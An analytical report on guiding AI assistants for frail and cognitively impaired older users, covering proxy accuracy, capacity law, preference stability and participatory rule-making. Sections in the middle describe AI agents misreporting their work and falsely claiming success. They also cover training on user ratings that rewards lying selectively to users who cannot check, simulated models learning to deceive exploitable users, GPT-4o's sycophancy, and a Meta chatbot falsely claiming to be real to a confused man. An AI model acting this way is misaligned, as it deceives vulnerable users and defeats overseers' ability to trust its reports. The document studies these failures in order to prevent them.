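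A high percentage can also hide how little a proxy knows. In one part of *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 proxies predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke or no treatment. They were right in 192 cases, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes every time would have been right in 97.5%. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa:

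κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this case the patients and the proxies each said yes 97.5% of the time. By chance alone, they would agree in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Of the five patients who did not want the drug, the proxies identified only one. An assistant's designers would have the same difficulty if they relied on relatives to identify the few people who did not want an alert that most people welcomed.

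Newer work on dementia gives similar figures. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found that proxies' median accuracy was 71%, with about half of the studies between 64% and 75%. In one study of 60 pairs, the average was only 39%. In another, proxies predicted whether the older person would want residential care, a less medical decision. They were right 79.5% of the time for people without cognitive impairment, but only 62.5% of the time for people with it, who are more likely to need a proxy.

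Proxies seem better at identifying what a person values than at judging how much it matters to them. Clayton and colleagues review a study of 267 pairs, each made up of a carer and a person with cognitive impairment. The carers could generally tell which values were important to the person, but they underestimated the importance of 16 out of 24. A daughter might therefore say correctly that her mother values privacy but underestimate how much, and the resulting design might give privacy too little weight.

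Researchers disagree about whether discussion helps proxies predict more accurately. Clayton and colleagues cite five articles in which planning or discussion was associated with better predictions. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, gives a more pessimistic account of the earlier research, and notes that discussion seems only to make proxies less likely to say they do not know. If so, talking may increase families' confidence without improving their accuracy.

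All of this applies only loosely to home technology. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out that more than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved treatment to save or sustain life. A daughter may know her mother's feelings about pill boxes much better than her feelings about ventilators, because she has seen her mother use a pill box. She also has more at stake, since she would receive the alerts.

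### What proxies know and what they want

The best argument for proxies is that some people would otherwise have no influence. A relative may know that a man who can no longer explain himself has always hated being fussed over, or that he takes his tablets only with tea. Relatives and professionals also live with the consequences. If the woman with the pill box has a stroke, her daughter may have to give up work to care for her. A doctor in Meng and colleagues' study defended human checks by saying, "At least doctors are accountable."

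Responsibility can also make people too cautious. If the mother had a stroke after a missed dose, everyone would notice and somebody might blame the daughter, but perhaps nobody else would know if the alerts made her mother feel watched in her own kitchen. A proxy may also have legitimate wishes of their own, such as a full night's sleep, lower care costs or fewer phone calls. At worst, a relative may use the technology to control someone, and Tiersen and colleagues cite evidence that smart-home devices can be part of a pattern of elder abuse.

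*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people acting as proxies for their partners believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put aside their own. Some of their errors may come from different attitudes to risk, according to the paper. A cautious husband could fully understand that his wife wants to live at home and still choose more monitoring than she would.

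A design team could learn more from proxies by asking them separately what they have seen the person do, what they think the person would want, and what they want themselves. The daughter might answer that her mother turns the tablet face down in the evening, that her mother would probably refuse the alerts, and that she herself would like to have them. If the team asked only whether the alerts are a good idea, she would probably give just the last answer.

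### Capacity for a particular decision

A team should ask whether the person can make the decision themselves before it turns to a proxy. Many legal systems assess capacity separately for each decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up or communicate a choice. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice is not enough to show otherwise. Others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that they cannot.

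Suppose the woman with the pill box had moderate dementia. She might be able to refuse calls after ten at night, because she would only need to understand what a call is and how she feels about it. She might also be able to decide about sharing her location if someone showed her the map her daughter would see. Deciding whether to stop the anticoagulant would be harder, because she would have to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding. An app that locked all her settings because of her diagnosis would take away all three decisions, including the two she might be able to make.

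The presumption of capacity also protects people who choose a risk. Advocates for disabled people speak of the "dignity of risk". Meng and colleagues cite Tanis and Lewis, who use the idea to argue that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and accept reasonable risks instead of being shielded from all of them. A woman who understands that she may lie on the floor for hours after a fall, and still refuses a camera, has made such a choice. The argument is weaker if she does not understand the risk, or if somebody else bears it, such as a neighbour in the same building when she leaves the gas on.

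### Four ways to reach a decision

Law and medical ethics offer several approaches when someone cannot easily decide alone.

| Approach | The question to answer | In the medicine case |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgement | What would she have chosen? | The daughter predicts that her mother would refuse alerts |
| Best interests | What would best protect and promote her interests? | A nurse weighs the risk of a stroke against the distress of being watched |
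| Supported decision-making | What does she choose, with help? | Someone shows her both kinds of message and she picks one |
| Advance statement | What did she say while she could decide? | A note from three years ago says "Ask me before you tell anyone" |

*Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) ranks substituted judgement above best interests. Proxies should follow the person's preferences and values if they can identify them with confidence, and otherwise act in the person's best interests. But one study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that 78% of proxies focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A developer who asks relatives for a substituted judgement may therefore get their view of the user's best interests instead.

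Some researchers propose using an algorithm to predict what a patient would have wanted. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced proxies, 21 of whom supported the idea. But the interviewees wanted proxies to decide how treatment choices are made, whatever the patient's preferences, and some feared that such tools could be biased against minorities or help to deny expensive care. An assistant that predicted a frail user's wishes from her conversations would raise similar fears, and she would struggle to correct it.

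In supported decision-making, the person still makes the decision. A supporter might explain the choice in short sentences, let her try each option for a week, or come back in the morning when she is more alert. The risk is that support becomes persuasion. Nine of the ten adult children in Berridge and Wetle's study thought they could persuade their mothers, so the person who will receive the alerts is a poor choice of supporter.

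Advance statements avoid some of that pressure, because people write them while they can still argue. Clayton and colleagues review guidance on planning for care at the end of life, much of which advises people to start early, record their values as well as their treatment choices, and repeat the conversation as the illness progresses. The same advice suits technology, because a list of permitted devices would soon be out of date. A statement such as "My daughter may know where I am if I am lost, but nobody may listen to my conversations" would apply even to devices not yet invented.

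A statement can become outdated because people change. The man who would once have been angry about limited information later found it just right, and a statement from his angrier years would have denied him a system that suited him. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes control as a continuing ability to decide what information is collected and who receives it, which a single document cannot provide. One reasonable rule would be to switch off a device if the person is distressed, whatever the statement says, but not to treat their being calm as permission to use a device they had refused. The rule favours switching off because that can be reversed, whereas a daughter cannot forget information she has already heard.

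### What the disability convention requires

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, goes further than most national laws on capacity. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. Any measure that affects this capacity must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, and be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. It must also be proportionate, last as short a time as possible and be reviewed regularly.

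Governments dispute how much this rules out. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that states must replace substitute decision-making with support. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of on what is in the person's best interests. Australia and Canada have declared that they read the article as allowing substitute decisions, with safeguards. The committee's position is hardest to apply to someone who has never expressed a relevant wish and cannot do so now, because any interpretation would be largely guesswork.

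The convention binds states and places no direct duty on app makers, but its safeguards make a useful checklist. The face scan required to set a new reminder time does badly on it. The requirement was out of proportion to the decision, and the man mentioned no end date and no way to challenge it. If his relative had chosen a reminder time for the relative's own convenience, the app would have enforced that choice.

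Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively, through organisations that represent them, when making laws, policies and other decisions that concern them. A public health service buying medicine assistants for thousands of homes could apply the same principle by involving an organisation led by people with dementia before it signs the contract. The organisation can criticise the alerts an assistant sends to relatives, so that no member has to do so in front of her own daughter.

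Not every frail person would have such an organisation to turn to. The convention covers people whose long-term impairments, combined with barriers around them, may keep them from taking a full part in society. Many frail people fit that description, but few think of themselves as disabled or belong to a group that speaks for disabled people. The leaders of these groups also need to be well enough to attend meetings. They might persuade the health service to make every assistant ask its user before contacting a relative, but somebody would still have to ask the woman with the pill box in a way she can answer.

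## Can people guide an assistant whose behaviour they cannot judge?

The woman with the pill box can answer some questions about her assistant better than anyone else, such as whether she minds her daughter knowing about a missed tablet. She can't answer others, and neither could most people without an impairment. If the assistant says it has ordered more of her anticoagulant, she can't tell from the conversation whether the order went through.

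### Four judgements

People who guide an assistant, by talking to designers or by rating its replies, may be making any of four judgements.

| Judgement | In the medicine case | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Which ends matter | She wants to avoid a stroke and to run her own life | Severe cognitive impairment, or difficulty putting values into words |
| How to trade them off | How much extra risk she would accept to keep her daughter out of it | Comparing several things at once, which impairment makes harder |
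| Whether a response serves them | Whether "take it with breakfast instead" is safe advice | Specialist knowledge, which most users lack |
| Whether the assistant did what it reported | Whether it really ordered the tablets | The action happens out of sight |

Cognitive impairment usually interferes least with choosing goals. A person with moderate dementia may be quite clear that she hates being watched. People without dementia can struggle to choose goals too. In *Empowering Older Patients in Advance Care Planning*, Ménard, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a digital tool for older adults with serious illness, who can find it hard to recognise their values and express them in a way that guides a decision.

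Weighing trade-offs demands more memory and attention, because a person must keep one consideration in mind while thinking about another. Judging whether a response is good depends mainly on what the user knows. A retired pharmacist with mild impairment may notice that the assistant has suggested a painkiller that is dangerous with an anticoagulant, while a healthy 30-year-old may not.

Hardly anyone can tell from a conversation whether the assistant did what it reported. Cognitive impairment makes this harder, since someone who forgets that an order was due won't notice that it never came. Physical frailty doesn't directly affect any of the four judgements, but a woman who can't walk to the pharmacy can't go there to check whether the assistant placed her order.

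A thumbs-up combines all four judgements in one signal. A developer who sees only the thumbs-up can't tell whether the woman pressed it because the assistant respects her wishes, because its advice sounds sensible, or because she believes it has ordered the tablets.

### An AI that argued back

An assistant can also influence the judgements people are able to make. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues at Kobe University tested whether ChatGPT could change people's minds about a trade-off between lives (*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, 2026). The participants were 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83.

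Participants took an intelligence test on the first day and considered two classic dilemmas on the second. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Participants rated each act on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite side. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the act again.

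| Participants who switched sides | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% | 37% |

Older participants switched sides more often, but the evidence for an age difference is weak (p = .08). If age made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time, and researchers conventionally want that figure below 5%. Tamura and colleagues also measured how far each rating moved. Older people's ratings moved significantly more in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

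Cognitive function was linked to changing sides only in the footbridge dilemma. Older people who changed sides there had scored lower on nine of the ten subtests. In an analysis of both age groups, people with an IQ score 15 points lower had about two and a half times the odds of changing sides. General trust in AI did not predict who would change sides in either dilemma. People who had found the judgement difficult were more likely to change sides in both dilemmas, and those with less confidence in their first answer were more likely to do so in the switch dilemma.

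These results provide little evidence about people with cognitive impairment. No participant reported a history of dementia, and the older group's average IQ was almost 116, where 100 is the average for a person's age. Age was also confounded with familiarity with language models, since 84% of the younger participants had used one before, compared with 12% of the older ones. Tamura and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they call its tests exploratory.

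The study also had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, as Tamura and colleagues acknowledge, and no group that answered twice without hearing any argument. Some participants might have changed their answers even without hearing an argument, or might have changed them because an experimenter had just shown them an objection.

An earlier study gives a rough idea of how many people change their judgements without hearing an argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 14% of the judgements switched sides, and in the footbridge dilemma only 10% did. The participants were mostly younger than Kobe's, and their seven-point scale had a neutral midpoint, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the difference between 10% and 37% is large enough that the Kobe procedure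 probably changed some minds.

The dilemmas have no agreed answer, and people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. But a change of mind becomes a problem when the assistant is arguing about its own rules. Suppose the woman with the pill box says she wants no messages sent to her daughter, the assistant gives five reasons for sending them, and she agrees. The developer's records would show her consent but not her earlier refusal.

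### Preferences formed by the question

Even when nobody argues for an option, the way a question is asked can change what people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research that supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that people construct their preferences. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the two figures are equivalent. The wording and order of survey questions also change the answers.

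In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that people could also reverse their view of which of two acts was more moral when the researchers asked in a different way. A designer could easily cause a similar effect with the medicine assistant. "Should it let your daughter know you're all right?" and "Should it report missed tablets to your daughter?" may describe the same message, but the woman might say yes to one and no to the other.

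People also answer the same question differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. They were less consistent when they found the choice difficult. In the larger study, the researchers asked the 82 participants to confirm each choice. They went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so slips probably explain little of the variation.

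Designers still can't ignore what people say. In the larger study's uncontroversial cases, participants gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. If a woman always says that nobody may film her in the bathroom, however the question is worded, her preference deserves a lot of weight, even if she had never thought about cameras until a researcher brought them up. Her answer deserves less weight if it changes with the wording, though designers can still learn that she finds the choice hard.

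### Preferences adapted to poor options

People may also have what philosophers call adaptive preferences, wanting little because they have learned to expect little. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value under structural inequality, because unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and obedience. A mild case is Arnstein's example of poor mothers who asked for playgrounds because they thought a modest request had the best chance. The 69-year-old man who told Meng and colleagues that limited information was now just right for him may be another.

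It is hard to tell an adaptive preference from a sensible adjustment. The man may have resigned himself to a poor system, or he may have found that long answers tire him. Calling a preference adaptive can also be an excuse for overruling someone. Frail people would be easy to overrule this way, since relatives and professionals often have their own ideas about what is good for them.

The fairest test is to offer the person the better option and see whether they keep it. Designers could give the man fuller answers for a fortnight, with a button that brings back the short ones. If he presses the button every day, his preference for short answers deserves weight, however he formed it. If the better option doesn't exist yet, the designers can still respect his preference in his own settings, because ignoring it would upset him now. They should be much more cautious about making it the default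 for other people with cognitive impairment, who may not have lowered their expectations.

An assistant used every day can cause this kind of adaptation. After a year of messages to her daughter, the woman may say she no longer minds, and nobody could be sure whether she had come to like the arrangement or had given up. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to consider how an assistant changes what people want over time, and whether people endorse the change on reflection. Their proposal is theoretical. It may also be hard to apply to someone with a poor memory, who may be unable to compare what she wants now with what she wanted a year ago.

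### What the assistant says it has done

Even a stable, well-informed preference is of limited use if the assistant misreports what it did. The best current evidence comes from software work, where researchers can compare an AI agent's final report with a record of its actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, sets of files to review. The tasks included checking mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. The researchers asked the agents to say what their review had covered and did not pressure them to hide anything.

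The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The test was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough to count as opening it. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything.

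Users notice this too, though often late. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of failures by AI agents, and 10.3% of the accounts described an agent that misrepresented its own actions. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files, and the user later discovered it had missed one. The figure doesn't measure how often agents do this, because it covers only what people chose to report and leaves out cases they never discovered.

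An assistant may also claim success just after an error. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and a record of a tool that had failed, such as a missing attachment or a crashed program. When told only to be accurate and helpful, the models made unsupported claims of success in 22.8% of responses.

For the first three models tested, the error rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers and near zero when the request was neutral. Each kind of request involved different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The result is still worrying for people with cognitive impairment. Someone who finds long answers hard to follow might sensibly ask "Did you order it, yes or no?", but that wording may also make a false yes more likely.

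### A medicine order nobody checks

Developers can make this problem worse by training an assistant on users' ratings. Suppose 80% of an assistant's medicine orders succeed. Users rate the assistant 1 when it says "done" and they believe it, and 0 when it honestly reports a failure. Users who can check, perhaps by phoning the pharmacy, rate a false "done" −1. The rest rate it 1 because they can't tell it from a true one.

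If q is the share of users who cannot check, the average rating depends on what the assistant does about the 20% of orders that fail:

Always honest: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Always says "done": 0.8 + 0.2 × [q − (1 − q)] = 0.8 + 0.2 × (2q − 1)

Lies only to those who cannot check: 0.8 + 0.2 × q

| Users who cannot check | Always honest | Always says "done" | Lies only to those who cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
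| 2% | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.804 |
| 30% | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.860 |
| 60% | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.920 |

An assistant that always says "done" scores higher than an honest one once more than half of users cannot check. An assistant that lies only to those users scores higher than an honest one however few they are. Harsher punishment from the users who can check would not deter this selective lying. If they gave −9 for a false "done", saying it to everyone would beat honesty only when more than 90% of users could not check, but the selective assistant would score the same as before, because it never lies to anyone who would notice.

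The selective strategy requires the assistant to recognise who cannot check. A user who asks twice in ten minutes what day it is gives a strong hint, and an assistant with a memory can collect many of these. It needn't be right every time, because lying to a group of users earns better ratings overall as long as more than half of them cannot check. The woman may eventually run out of tablets, but by then she has given her rating, and she may not connect the shortage with what the assistant told her.

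At 2%, the gain is only 0.004 per order, and the arithmetic can't show whether training would pick up such a small advantage.

### Training on users' approval

Early simulations suggest that an assistant can learn through training to find a small group of exploitable users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant lied that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had happened.

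The result about small minorities comes from a different scenario, in which users talked to a chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users exploitable, meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. After this training, it scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

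Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little for the chatbot, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Even the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, was small by today's standards, and all the users were simulated. None had dementia, and gullibility is not the same as cognitive impairment. The simulations show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that any company's assistant does it.

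OpenAI had a related problem with real users a few months later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

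Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it with the fault anyway, partly because a small group of users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, though it has not suggested that the model singled out vulnerable people.

OpenAI observed in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference." That is true, but more personal settings would not necessarily have solved the problem of sycophancy, because each user might have received the kind of flattery they liked best.

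Other developers have had smaller versions of the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a team trained models to earn heart-shaped "Love Reactions" from users. People tend to send them when they say goodbye, and the most aggressively trained version began to repeat "bye, sending love!" The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) rejects models of users' ratings as a direct training target and uses them only as an extra score when ranking possible responses. One reason is that users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer and gave none to a clarifying question. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to stop asking questions such as "Do you mean the morning tablet or the evening one?"

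### A chatbot that claimed to be real

In early 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, exchanged messages with Big sis Billie, a chatbot made by Meta. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs what happened from interviews with his family and a transcript of the chats. Wongbandue had recovered physically from a stroke in 2017, but his family said he had never regained his mental focus. He had recently been confused at times and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first free appointment was three months away, so he had no diagnosis.

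The chatbot flirted with him and suggested meeting. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL". It then gave him an address in New York. On the evening of 25 March he set off for the train, although his family had tried all day to stop him. He fell near a car park on the way, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

The transcript shows that the chatbot invited him and lied about being real, but not why it did so. The report does not indicate that Meta had trained the chatbot on ratings like those in the simulations, or that the chatbot treated him differently because he was confused. A Reuters reporter who tested Meta's chatbots four months after his death received similar invitations and assurances. Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal rules, which Reuters saw, did not forbid chatbots from telling users they were real people.

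Wongbandue asked the right question, but he had to rely on the chatbot for the answer. A notice at the top of the chat said AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the chatbot's name, while a blue tick beside its picture suggested the profile was authentic.

He also hesitated when the chatbot declared its feelings, writing "Well let wait and see" and proposing that they meet first. He later wanted very much to make the trip, but that wish was based on a false belief the chatbot had given him, so it was poor evidence of what he would have wanted if he had known the truth.

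### Asking better questions

Designers can begin by asking about goals, which people with cognitive impairment can most often judge. In one study reviewed in *Interventions for improving self-direction in people with dementia*, people with dementia and their family carers discussed daily life using Talking Mats, picture cards that people arrange on a mat to show how they feel about each topic. They felt significantly more involved than in other discussions. This shows that the cards improved the conversation for them, but it doesn't show that their answers were more accurate. The woman might sort "my daughter" and "doing things myself" into the same happy pile, and her designers, or experts who turn such goals into rules, would still have to learn which should take priority when the two conflict.

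Showing people the consequences of each option helps them weigh trade-offs. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* describes three studies of a video about advanced dementia. After watching it, older patients were more likely to say that they would want care aimed at comfort rather than at prolonging life, and less likely to change their minds over the next six weeks. The largest study was a randomised trial with 200 patients.

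A one-sided film could also produce answers that last, so a stable choice is not necessarily well informed. For the medicine assistant, designers could show the woman the message her daughter would receive, then show her what might happen if nobody received one. They would need to present the stroke and the loss of privacy with equal care, and have someone who opposes the alerts check the script.

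Asking again on other days reduces the effect of a bad morning or a persuasive visitor. Suppose that on any one day the woman gives her usual answer with a probability of 0.86, roughly the figure for the controversial cases in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study. If her answers on different days are independent, the chance that at least two out of three match her usual answer is

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.95

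Three visits would therefore identify her usual answer more reliably than one, but they would not correct a misunderstanding she has every day. Designers should also vary the wording, because her answers to a repeated leading question would mostly reflect how it was phrased. If she refuses to discuss the subject, they should not pester her with two more visits.

### Checking what happened

Better questions can't reveal whether the assistant ordered the tablets, but a clearer report helps to some extent. When Zhu and colleagues required models to state the status, the evidence, the limitation and the next action, false claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% under a plain instruction to be transparent. In this format, the medicine assistant might say, "I haven't ordered your tablets. The pharmacy's website did not respond. I don't know if they have your tablets. You could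 phone them, or I can try again at nine."

Every task in that experiment involved a failure, so nobody knows whether the format would make an assistant report that successful orders had failed. The assistant also fills in the form itself, so someone else has to compare its report with a record it can't write, such as the pharmacy's confirmation. A pharmacist or an independent auditor could do this, or a daughter if her mother is happy for her to see the orders.

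Checks can also change what pays in training. Suppose an auditor inspects a share a of the orders, and the developer replaces the user's rating with −P whenever the auditor finds a false "done". For failed orders from users who cannot check, a lie then earns an average of

(1 − a) − a × P

while honesty earns 0. Lying stops paying when a is greater than 1/(1 + P). If P is 1, the auditor has to inspect more than half of the orders. If P is 9, a little over one in ten is enough. This works only if the assistant cannot tell which orders the auditor will inspect. It also covers only what the auditor looks for, and a booking assistant that talks people out of travelling makes no false claim for an auditor to find.

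People can still contribute evidence when they can't judge the assistant's actions or explain their objections. If the woman cries after a reminder, turns the tablet face down or stops answering, her designers should treat that as a sign that something is wrong, even if her ratings are high. Somebody then has to find the cause, which may have nothing to do with the assistant. Calm is weaker evidence than distress, because a person who has been told that her pills are on the way has every reason to be calm, whether or not that is true.

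For the same reason, developers should use her distress as a signal to call in a person and should not train the assistant to reduce it, because rewarding the assistant for keeping her calm would further reward it for saying "done".

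## How can workshop findings become rules for a deployed assistant?

When one user turns her tablet face down, someone can look into her case, but that won't change how the assistant treats the next user. To change its behaviour more widely, developers have to turn what people say and do into a form they can use. The four main options are a line in the model specification, ratings for training, a personal setting, or an evaluation (a test run on each version of the assistant).

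### One finding in four forms

In a hypothetical workshop, 20 frail people without cognitive impairment discuss the missed dose. Fifteen want the assistant to ask them before it alerts a relative. Most of the 15 care about who knows about their health, while a few only want to avoid worrying anyone. Nine of the 15 also want the assistant to alert the relative anyway if they don't answer, because they may be lying on the floor. The other five want automatic alerts.

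| Destination | The finding in that form | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification | "Ask users before telling a relative about their health, except in an emergency." | The five who disagreed, and what the nine meant by an emergency |
| Training ratings | Raters prefer a response that asks first to one that sends the message | The reasons, the exception and who the raters were |
| Personal setting | "Ask me before contacting my daughter": on | The reasons, the exception, and anyone who never finds the setting |
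| Evaluation | In 100 simulated missed doses, count the messages sent before the user has agreed | The reasons, and any situation nobody thought to simulate |

A specification reaches the most people, so its writers have to use general terms. A document that governs hundreds of millions of conversations is unlikely to mention anticoagulants. If it mentions "health" instead, the rule will also cover people nobody at the workshop was thinking of, such as a man of 30 whose wife wants to know about his drinking.

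Ratings from frail people can have little effect when pooled with everyone else's. If each of the 20 compared 15 pairs of responses, they would add 300 comparisons, or 0.3% of a set of 100,000. Few older people take part in this kind of work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a group of annotators who were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), a study designed to include diverse values, 46 of the 1,095 participants were over 60.

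A personal setting is the only one of the four that lets the 15 and the five each have what they want. An evaluation shows whether the other three have worked but does not change the assistant. A careful team would probably use several of the four for the same finding.

### STELA's focus groups

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried writing a chatbot's rules from group discussions. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight focus groups with 44 people from four communities in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The researchers chose these communities partly because they have historically been marginalised.

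Experts on hateful speech first listed themes for each community, such as the stereotype that Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations between a hostile user and a chatbot. For each session, they picked six to ten conversations that were neither harmless nor plainly offensive. Participants rated the chatbot's replies on a seven-point scale, discussed them in a 90-minute video call with a professional moderator, and rated them again.

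Two researchers turned the participants' comments into rules. For example, when a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Four outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said. The researchers then compared the resulting 38 rules with the published rules for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, placing some in more than one.

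| Share of labels in each category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respecting rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Participants wanted the chatbot to be even-handed, cite its sources, admit uncertainty and give context. Developers had focused on preventing harm. The comparison shows that users and developers can have different priorities, though it is dated because Anthropic has replaced the constitution that Bergman and colleagues used.

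Some of the difference probably comes from what participants saw. They discussed replies about race, gender and culture, which would naturally lead them to talk about impartiality. Nobody showed them an assistant that could send a message to a relative. The lack of rules about rights, a category that includes privacy, is therefore poor evidence that these communities care little about privacy.

STELA did not recruit any group by age or disability. Ages varied within each group, so an older woman would have spoken in a group of women rather than a group of older people. The women's groups asked the chatbot to be inclusive of people with different abilities, which is the closest the published findings come to addressing disability.

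One rule shows why this gap matters. Three of the communities objected to a chatbot making assumptions about users. The researchers merged their objections into a rule that the chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. This rule would stop an assistant from treating a woman as confused because she is 83. But it might also stop the assistant from switching to shorter sentences if she asked what day it was twice in ten minutes. People with dementia might have wanted an exception, or they might have welcomed the rule as it stands.

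Bergman and colleagues say the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. Participants did not have to reach agreement, talk to the chatbot or propose rules themselves. The researchers also leave open whether rules written this way reduce harm more than developers' own rules.

### A thousand people and the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise, tied to a specification that the company uses. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four prepared responses, explained their ranking, scored the company's criteria and added their own. They had to be able to read English but could explain their rankings in their own language.

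The participants did not comment on the Model Spec itself, so OpenAI compared their views with it by having a model rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The company probably counted agreement over pairs of responses, in which case a random ranking would have scored 50%. The model that did the ranking was also trained on human preferences, so some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the specification. An average can also hide a small group that disagrees. If 980 people agreed with the model 81% of the time and 20 frail people only 31% of the time, the average would still be 80%.

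OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against what participants had written. The researcher caught subtleties that the automated approach missed, such as how participants wanted the assistant to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent.

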